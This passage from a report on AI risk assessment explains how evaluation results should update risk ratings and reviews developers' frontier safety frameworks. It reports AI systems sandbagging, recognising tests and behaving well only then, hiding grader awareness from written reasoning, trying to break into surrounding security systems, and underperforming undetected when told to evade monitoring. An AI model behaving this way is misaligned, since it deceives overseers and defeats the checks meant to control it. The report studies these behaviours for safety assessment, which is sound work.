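The effect depends on the type of test. A model might deliberately do badly on a capability evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. In a safeguard evaluation, it might refuse more often than it would for an ordinary user. Behavioural evaluations are the most vulnerable to this, because a model that recognises the test may treat the opportunity to misbehave as fake. Barnett and Thiergart say that "honeypots", in which testers give a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved, can reveal bad behaviour but can't provide robust evidence of its absence.

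The likelihood ratio shows how much this matters. Take the clean campaign from earlier, which detects a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags an acceptable one 10% of the time, and suppose it is now a behavioural test. Suppose also that some share $a$ of dangerous models would recognise any such test and behave well throughout. A dangerous model then passes with probability

$$a + (1-a) \times 0.1.$$

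Starting from the developer's 10% probability that the model is dangerous, with invented values for $a$, the results are:

| Dangerous models that recognise every test | Probability of danger after one clean campaign | After two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

Even if only a fifth of dangerous models recognise tests, one clean campaign is much weaker evidence of safety, and a second adds little. In the bottom two rows, the second clean campaign slightly raises the probability of danger. This is because most dangerous models that pass the first campaign recognise tests and are certain to pass again, whereas an acceptable model has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged. Perfect behaviour across many tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety if the tests are easy to recognise.

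To use a table like this, an assessor has to know how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and counting how often the model mentions being tested doesn't measure that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports "concerning hints" that the model could recognise tests, and that it tended to think about how graders would score its answers. Anthropic judged the effects on behaviour to be modest but worth watching. It also experimented with inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. This is closer to what an assessor needs because it compares behaviour with and without the recognition. The card includes preliminary evidence that the model was sometimes aware of a grader without saying so in its written reasoning, so counts based on that reasoning are probably too low.

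Testers can partly address sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on examples of people doing the task and seeing whether its score jumps. Clymer and colleagues consider this the best available way to rule out hidden ability, although they warn that advanced systems might be able to resist the training. The method also requires people who can do the task, and nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

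For behavioural tests, the most useful check is a record of real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview relies partly on the record of earlier models. Anthropic argues that those models weren't good enough at concealment to hide harmful goals reliably across a huge volume of use, so their clean record suggests that its training methods tend not to produce such goals. It gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview is a larger advance on its predecessor than previous models were on theirs. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model could keep a clean record for months because it had decided it couldn't risk being caught.

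### When a test can no longer rule anything out

A capability test is saturated when strong models score so close to the maximum that the score can't distinguish models above a threshold from those below it. Similarly, a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms reads 150 whether the person weighs 151 or 250.

One of the sample proxy tasks in Clymer and colleagues is to score above 50% on a set of questions about developing biological weapons. If a model scores 30%, its developer has the start of an inability argument. A score of 95% removes that argument but doesn't show that the model could help anyone make a weapon, because answering questions is much easier than doing the work. Harmless and dangerous models might both score 95%, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The developer then can't use the result to lower the rating and has little reason to raise it.

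Tests tend to saturate just before their results would matter most. Proxy tasks are usually easier than the real task, since testers can't ethically have an amateur try to build a weapon. Models therefore master the proxy while they may still be some way from the threshold, and the developer loses its best evidence of safety when it is most uncertain. The developer can then write a harder test, or assume that the model has crossed the threshold and rely on safeguards.

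A developer can also compare a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, a more capable model it had assessed earlier. Such a comparison can justify rating the new model no higher than the old one, but it can't show that either is below a threshold. Any mistake in the first assessment also carries over to the second.

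A test can also be too hard to be useful. If every model scores zero, including those that could help an attacker in practice, a zero is no evidence of safety. This problem is easier to overlook than every model scoring near the maximum, because a zero looks like a pass.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a developer has dealt with all of this as well as it can and estimates the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a million. That figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the other possibility. Call the risk $r_1$ if the argument is sound and $r_2$ if it isn't, and let $f$ be the chance that it isn't. The total risk is then

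$$R = (1-f)\,r_1 + f\,r_2.$$

A risk report supplies only $r_1$. Suppose the developer's argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total is

$$10^{-6} \times 0.99 + 10^{-3} \times 0.01 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the developer's figure. About nine tenths of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

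| | Risk if the argument holds | Chance that it fails | Risk if it fails | Total, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.10 |
| A test lowers the first figure tenfold | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.01 |
| Other evidence lowers the chance of failure tenfold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.20 |
| A new control lowers the risk after failure tenfold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.20 |

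The test in the second row may be excellent, but it lowers the total by only 8%. Even if it reduced the first figure to zero, the total would still be 1 in 100,000.

The formula has the same shape as the earlier one for controls that may or may not work. There the doubt was about the controls, and a good test could remove it. Here the doubt also covers the test and the reasoning built on it. Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The theory may be inadequate, the model that applies the theory to the case may be inadequate, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. Let $T$, $M$ and $C$ mean that the theory, the model and the calculation, respectively, are good enough. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, the chance that the argument is sound is

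$$1 - f = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

For the imaginary developer, the theory might be that every attacker needs the same laboratory step. The model would include the assumption that the proxy tasks represent that step, and the calculation would include the automated judge's scoring. Running more of the same prompts would not check any of these.

A 1% chance of failure isn't especially pessimistic. If each of the five claims in an inability argument is 99% certain, and they are independent, there is a nearly 5% chance that at least one is false. Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields. One analysis suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and papers can have serious flaws without being retracted. About 1% to 2% of drug administrations in hospitals have a dose error. In a sample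 of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly from rounding and transcription.

They also give examples of experts making mistakes when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Physicists assessing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the yearly risk that it would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong. The accelerator had run for five years before two other researchers noticed that the argument relied too heavily on the Earth's survival so far, which is poor evidence of safety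 because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. The corrected argument gave an even lower risk, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the risk was underestimated.

In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic reports errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It doesn't consider them a significant danger for that model but says the same standard of rigour wouldn't be good enough for more capable models.

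The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument fails. A sensible starting value is the risk the assessor would have estimated without the argument, because a failed argument for safety doesn't prove danger. For the imaginary developer, this was a yearly chance of 1 in 900. Two clean campaigns lowered it to 1 in 8,800. If there is a 10% chance that the campaigns tested the wrong thing, the overall yearly risk is about 1 in 4,700, which cancels nearly all the benefit of the second campaign.

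This correction matters only when the stated risk is very small. If an assessor already puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, a small doubt about the argument makes almost no difference. The same doubt matters a great deal at the lowest likelihood levels, which are the ones a developer hopes to reach by passing tests. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which a physicist speaking about the Large Hadron Collider mentioned a probability of disaster below $10^{-40}$. No chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support that figure, so the real uncertainty is almost entirely about whether the reasoning is correct.

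### A bound is not an estimate

The accelerator debate produced another warning about low risk figures. The assessors of RHIC had reasoned that if the danger were larger than a certain size, the Moon or distant stars would already show signs of it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that this argument gives only an upper bound, and the true risk could be anywhere from zero to just under it.

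Kent tests a bound by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew that the risk was exactly that high. If they wouldn't, the bound alone isn't reassuring enough. One group had calculated a bound of 2 in 100 million over the accelerator's ten years of operation and called it "safe and stringent". With six billion people alive, that risk equals 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The group also claimed that the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years, but at the bound, one disaster would be expected in that time.

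The 0.57% limit on harmful outputs from the 520 prompts is a bound of this kind. If the developer ran 5,200 prompts and none produced a harmful output, the limit would fall to about 0.058%. But an assessor who already believed the rate was around 1 in 100,000 would hardly change that estimate, so the likelihood in the register should stay about the same.

Kent's worst-case rule applies when someone offers a bound as the whole case for going ahead. The earlier advice to be candid rather than conservative applies to a likelihood entry, which should be the assessor's best estimate, with the bound recorded next to it. Assessors can also err by writing down an estimate that has no basis. Kent discusses a report that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, put the chance that a bomb test would destroy the world at slightly under three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked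 on the underlying physics, suggested decades later that Compton had made the number up.

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but the developer needs an upper bound. To get one, the developer has to add assumptions about elicitation and future tools, and the bound is only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Whether any reduction is possible

An obvious objection is that every argument has some chance of being wrong, so this reasoning seems to imply that no evidence could ever justify a very low rating. It might even forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove with certainty that doing so won't cause a disaster.

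Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. That answer doesn't help with a model that might assist a biological attack, because the mechanism there is plausible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses a related worry, that a large enough imagined harm could justify banning anything, however improbable the harm. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply supports taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't explain how a rating could come down.

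Critics may also say that doubt about an argument could make the true risk lower as easily as higher. This is often true, but if the estimate is one in a million, the true risk can be lower by at most that amount, while it could be higher by far more.

The better answer to the main objection is that the developer can reduce the chance of failure. Suppose the developer finds another argument that would on its own support a figure of one in a million, also with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. The total then falls from 1.1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in a million, a tenfold reduction, compared with 8% from improving the original test.

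Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider, which some feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They gave three arguments, each covering the case in which the previous one fails. The first was that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, it should still be unable to shed its electric charge quickly, and then the black holes that cosmic rays would have been making on Earth should have been just as dangerous, yet the Earth is still here. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed old, dense stars that astronomers can still see.

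How much this helps depends on whether the arguments share assumptions. If half of the developer's possible mistakes would ruin both of its arguments, both fail 0.5% of the time and the total falls by only 45%. Kent raised this problem about RHIC, where the evidence from the Moon and stars relied on some of the same physics as the theoretical case for safety. Anthropic's update for Mythos Preview has a similar overlap. It assesses separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether monitoring and security would stop it, and describes its sources of evidence as "often independent". But both assessments use tests of how well the model can act covertly. If those tests underestimated the model, both assessments would understate the risk.

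For the imaginary developer, another 520 prompts from the same list would share nearly every assumption of the first 520. A capability test on a model without safeguards would share fewer, and evidence that attackers can't obtain the necessary materials would share almost none. The developer can also lower the chance of failure without a new test by having outsiders look for mistakes in the argument. Six external reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's safety case and found enough gaps to make it less reassuring. A developer that commissions such a review has to be willing to raise a rating as well as lower it.

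## How AI developers and regulators turn evaluation results into risk levels

Few AI developers publish anything like the imaginary developer's register entry. Most large developers instead assess whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, have such thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define thresholds and how they assess whether a model has reached them. A developer can decide from a passed evaluation that a model has not reached a threshold without changing the model's risk rating.

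### Ruling a threshold out

Developers use proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for dangerous work, as early warnings. They learn more from a low score than from a high one, because many harmless models also score high.

In a hypothetical case, a model past the threshold would score below the warning line 2% of the time, and a model short of it would do so 70% of the time. An assessor who starts with a 10% probability that the model is past the threshold would lower it to 0.3% after a low score and raise it to 27% after a high one. The low score may be good enough to act on. After a high score, the developer needs a better test, or safeguards while it waits for one.

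Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests of this kind, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group, which can:

- find that the model has crossed the threshold, and recommend safeguards;
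- find that it hasn't, if the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, and recommend no further action;
- ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts, an outside evaluation or a laboratory study.

OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation.

"No further action" means that OpenAI doesn't have to add safeguards. The risk can still have gone up, because a new model can come much closer to the threshold than the last one and still pass. METR quotes OpenAI's judgement that versions of deep research, an OpenAI research tool, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats when they ran without safeguards, which means they were still below the threshold.

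The threshold may also concern a different harm from the one in the register. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far above California's minimum for a catastrophic risk. A model could fall below OpenAI's threshold because it can't help anyone kill thousands, but still belong in a register row for an attack that kills a hundred.

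OpenAI tries to keep models from passing its capability tests by accident. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and best scaffolding available, and fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights. Even so, it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's capabilities. It reassesses a model when the ways people can use it change significantly, such as when users are allowed to fine-tune it. If OpenAI has already placed a model below High, a smaller model made from it ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, so one pass can cover several products.

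METR found that seven of the twelve policies commit to full elicitation. Nine of the developers set capability thresholds, and of these only Magic and xAI lack such a commitment. METR also singles out these two for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A low benchmark score is weak grounds for ruling out a dangerous capability if nobody has tried hard to raise the score.

### OpenAI's scorecard and what replaced it

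OpenAI's original policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was much closer to a risk register. The company kept a scorecard for four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It rated each one low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigations. OpenAI would release a model only if every rating after mitigations was medium or lower.

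The two columns correspond roughly to inherent and residual risk. A model could be rated high before mitigations and medium after them, so a developer could use good results from a safeguard test to justify a lower published level. This gave OpenAI a reason to build and test safeguards, but it also meant that whether OpenAI could release a model might depend on how generously its own staff judged those safeguards.

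The 2025 version has only two levels, High and Critical, and both describe what the model can do before accounting for safeguards. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its decisions.

Safeguards are now covered in a separate Safeguards Report, which lists how the harm could occur, gives the evidence that each safeguard works, and assesses the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The result from the 520 clean prompts would go in the Safeguards Report. It could help the imaginary developer get permission to release its model, but it couldn't change a finding that the model was High.

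This separation is an improvement because, as Bowen and colleagues argued, it lets a reader tell a weak model from a strong one that refuses. But the residual-risk assessment has no published scale, so outsiders can't see whether a good result on a safeguard test changed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the types of safeguard sensible but says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

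An objection in the same critique concerns the wording of the High threshold for cybersecurity, which applies when a model automates attacks or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. A model might greatly increase what human hackers can do before it can automate their work. Such a model would pass a safety test for automation, and an assessor who lowered its cyberattack rating as a result would overlook the risk from hackers who use it.

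For its biological threshold, OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with that of the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases from one model to the next add up. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the previous one, every small increase could count as a pass while the total risk grew.

### High as a precaution

Until 2025, OpenAI could argue that its models were too limited to cause severe harm even without safeguards. It gave up that argument for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

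Other developers made similar decisions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think alongside ChatGPT Agent as cases where the developer assumed, as a precaution, that the model might have reached a biological threshold.

A precautionary designation gives very little information about likelihood. Under the earlier rule for release decisions, a developer that considers a missed danger 100 times worse than an unnecessary precaution should treat a model as High unless the probability of danger is below about 1%. Two models labeled High could then have probabilities of 3% and 95%. An assessor who copies "High" from a company's announcement into the likelihood column of a register is mistakenly treating a decision about precautions as an estimate of probability.

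The opposite confusion is also possible. Suppose the developer first gave its model a 20% probability of being past the threshold and treated it as High. After a good test, the developer lowers that estimate to 4%. Under the rule above, the model should still keep its High designation and all its safeguards, so a register would show the benefit of the test only if it recorded the probability.

The case for precaution is strong when the developer already has suitable safeguards, since applying them to another model takes modest effort. The burden is greater when the safeguards are new or interfere with ordinary work. Critics can also fairly object that a label loses meaning if every strong model receives it. But if developers wait for proof that a model can help someone build biological weapons, that proof might come from an attack.

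### A pass on the most dangerous version

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI couldn't rely on safeguards once other people had the weights, so it had to establish that the model would stay below the High threshold even if someone tried to make it dangerous.

OpenAI's researchers therefore played that part. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges. They then compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3 on the tests overall, and OpenAI concluded that it was also below High.

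OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is far better evidence about capability than safe responses to prompts with the safeguards on. OpenAI's researchers were skilled, had plenty of computing power and wanted the model to succeed, so weak elicitation is less of a concern than usual. But the comparison is limited because OpenAI believed the reference model, o3, to be below the threshold, and a positive control would be a model known to be above it. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it would have made the same mistake about gpt-oss.

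The finding also has to remain true after release, because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. A pass wouldn't justify a lower rating for the release as a whole, either. If the imaginary developer published its model's weights after a test like this, it would lose the classifier and the ability to ban users, so its residual rating might have to rise even though the model had passed.

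### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

GPT-6 Astra is a case where a developer, OpenAI, couldn't get a pass. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber capability for the model, which was still in development. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

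OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of preliminary tests and expert opinion. Before it had a final result, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring for risky actions wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

The final decision took another 25 days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI didn't rely on that score, because Astra might have seen the flaws or their solutions during training, and built a new version of the test. This version used 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used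 two previously unknown flaws.

Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The expert tests matched the threshold's wording much more closely than either benchmark did.

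Astra also passed some narrow tests. OpenAI gave models impossible or very difficult hacking tasks and an apparent chance to break into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get around its refusals of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cited both results to explain why it thought the safeguards were good enough for release, but didn't use either to lower the capability level.

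Eight days later OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in the behavioural tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. It told readers to weigh the clean results together with the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. In tests where OpenAI's staff instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI's framework addresses deliberate underperformance by using an elicitation method that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. A low score from a model like Astra would need one of these steps before it could be used to rule out a capability.

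The episode also showed that OpenAI's April 2025 framework does not define the standard that safeguards for Critical capabilities must meet. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet that standard, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August, OpenAI halted some work on Astra and continued other work under stricter controls. It released the model in September. OpenAI has publicly described many of those controls, but the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published, so outsiders have no stated Critical standard to compare them with.

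OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, acknowledges that the company needs something broader. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Passing the review lets a model advance to a stage where it has more access and more ways to cause harm, so the risk could easily be higher afterward than before.

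On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Because perplexity measures general ability, a developer couldn't stay below such a threshold by showing that its model does badly on a weapons test.

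### Google DeepMind's alerts and Anthropic's reports

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to the company's framework, as quoted by METR, Google DeepMind staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then define each level as the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. If that set is correct, a narrow test showing that the model lacks one of those capabilities could rule out the whole pathway, but not pathways that the staff didn't foresee.

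Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are scores on early-warning tests that a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. A model below the alert threshold can continue until the next round of testing. A model above it gets a fuller assessment, after which the company may still conclude that it hasn't reached the critical level. Two models can therefore both be "below the critical level" on very different evidence, so a register should record whether each one passed the early-warning tests or the fuller assessment.

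Google DeepMind defines the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This threshold is unusually close to a risk rating because expected harm combines likelihood and severity, but an assessor would need something like the SaferAI method to estimate expected harm from an early-warning score.

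Anthropic used to define its weapons thresholds mainly by who would benefit. In version 2.2 of its policy, which METR quotes, one threshold covered significant help to people with basic technical training, and a higher one covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The current one has a threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2).

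The current policy also requires periodic risk reports, in which Anthropic combines evidence about a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, and rates the resulting risk in words such as "very low". In current company practice, this is the closest equivalent to the residual rating in a register. Outsiders have disputed some of the 2026 ratings. A pass on one test can contribute directly to the rating because the rating covers all the evidence together. But a reader can't tell how much the pass contributed, because the risk estimate can change a lot without changing the verbal rating, just as it can without changing a likelihood level.

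### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains more detailed requirements for testing. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety or society. The definitions must refer to the model's capabilities, and the tiers must include at least one that the model hasn't reached.

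Under that last requirement, a developer whose model reaches the top tier must define a higher one and show that the model falls short of it. The developer will therefore always have a tier to report as "not reached", however dangerous the model becomes.

METR's example framework, which draws mainly on the code but may not fully comply with it, sets out what signatories would need for their tests:

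- internal validity, so that the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test;
- external validity, so that the result carries over to real use;
- reproducibility, so that someone else could repeat the test and get the same result;
- state-of-the-art elicitation, along with open-ended testing for behaviour nobody expected.

The imaginary developer's 520 prompts might do well on reproducibility but would do badly on external validity.

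The code also requires signatories to leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, testers failed to draw out its full ability, or people get around its safeguards. In METR's example, one cyberattack tier covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Suppose a model manages only three-hour challenges. If better elicitation could double that, and later improvements could double it again before the next assessment, the developer has to plan for 12 hours, which is above the eight-hour threshold.

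When a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. It also has to update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Favorable evidence doesn't require an update, although the signatory may include it in the next assessment.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers these legal duties under both the EU code and California's law. When it announced this document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

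### Whether a level can come down

METR found nine elements that the company policies have in common, including conditions for halting development and commitments to update the policy itself. A rule for lowering a risk level after a pass isn't among them. The documents differ in what a level describes, and therefore in how it could fall:

| Document | What the level describes | How it could come down |
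|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Risk before and after mitigations | Good safeguard results could lower the level after mitigations |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Capability | A new finding that the model is below the threshold, with no set standard of proof |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Overall risk, in words | Anthropic's judgement in its next report |
| EU code | Capability tier, and whether the risk is acceptable | New safeguards or evidence, then reassessment |
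| METR's example, for biology | Capability, presumed from benchmark scores | Stronger evidence, such as a laboratory study |

METR's example comes closest to a rule. A developer presumes that a model is in the biological tier if it scores about as well on benchmarks as models that earlier received precautionary designations. The presumption stands unless later evidence indicates otherwise, such as a study in a real laboratory that measures how much the model helps people. Another set of benchmark questions presumably wouldn't be enough, because the evidence for removing the designation has to measure the real danger more directly than the evidence that led to it.

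Under the wording of Microsoft's policy, a model's risk level can fall too easily. The policy, as quoted by METR, has four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A model is "low" if it doesn't respond to questions about developing and delivering an attack, or responds only with public information. Read literally, that would let the imaginary developer claim the lowest level because its model refused 520 prompts, even if the model knew enough to be dangerous. Microsoft probably doesn't intend this reading, since it says it assigns levels after a deeper assessment of capability, but the wording doesn't distinguish a model that is unable to help from one that refuses.

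OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A developer could write a similar rule for passed evaluations, with a named trigger, a test of overall risk and a public statement.

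The policies contain little about lowering a level, for a sensible reason. A given model doesn't lose abilities over time, so once it has clearly crossed a threshold, no later test should lower its level. Astra, for example, will still be able to break out of a browser. But the policies lack a rule for cases where a developer assigned a level on a suspicion, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, and later evidence could show that the suspicion was wrong.

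Some people would leave the rule out even there, because a developer with a commercial interest in a lower risk level could keep commissioning studies until one gave a passing result. The developer could avoid this problem by choosing the study, the positive control and the required result before testing, and by publishing every study it commissions. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds in advance for adding safeguards and could do the same for removing them.

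## Recent AI risk ratings compared with the evidence behind them

Anthropic rates its risks in words, and it publishes enough of the evidence for outsiders to argue about whether the words fit. Its first report of this kind, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February, and a second followed in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered the August change for misalignment, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covered automated research. Three of the ratings moved as follows:

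| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (called "sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |

All three ratings went up. The other February rating, for novel chemical and biological weapons, was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a newsletter writer's commentary on the August report, points out that nobody seems to have a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium".

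### Sixteen employees and a "very low" rating

The risk from automated research is that AI speeds up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that people lose control of the AI doing the research. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands that field best. In February, it argued that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't yet perform at the level of an entry-level researcher, so the model was nowhere near automating research as a whole and the risk of a catastrophe was very low.

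Most of the tests no longer supported this. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. On another set, the designer had chosen 0.6 as the score below which Anthropic could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so it did not pass. This is far from proof of danger, because the margin is tiny and the threshold was one person's judgement. But an assessor who would have cited a score of 0.59 as reassurance should treat 0.613 as slight evidence of danger.

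That left a survey of 16 technical staff as the main evidence. Anthropic asked them whether, with better scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none believed the model met the threshold. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

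METR, the research organisation that compared company policies, reviewed this part of the report with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds that the evidence in the report is not enough to show this.

Its most damaging finding is that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 49% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero.

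To see how much this matters, split the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(E) \times P(F \mid E) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid F),$$

where $E$ means that the model can replace an entry-level researcher and $F$ means that it can automate research as a whole. The survey was only about $P(E)$. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the other two factors is 10%. If $P(E)$ is just under 50%, the risk is almost 0.5%. If $P(E)$ is 1%, the risk is 0.01%. METR suggests adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", and on these figures that option would lower the ceiling on the risk fiftyfold.

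Replacing a junior researcher is a much lower bar than automating a whole field, so a model that can't do the first has some margin before it can do the second. This is a sensible argument in Anthropic's defence, but it depends on $P(F \mid E)$, which nobody asked the 16 employees about.

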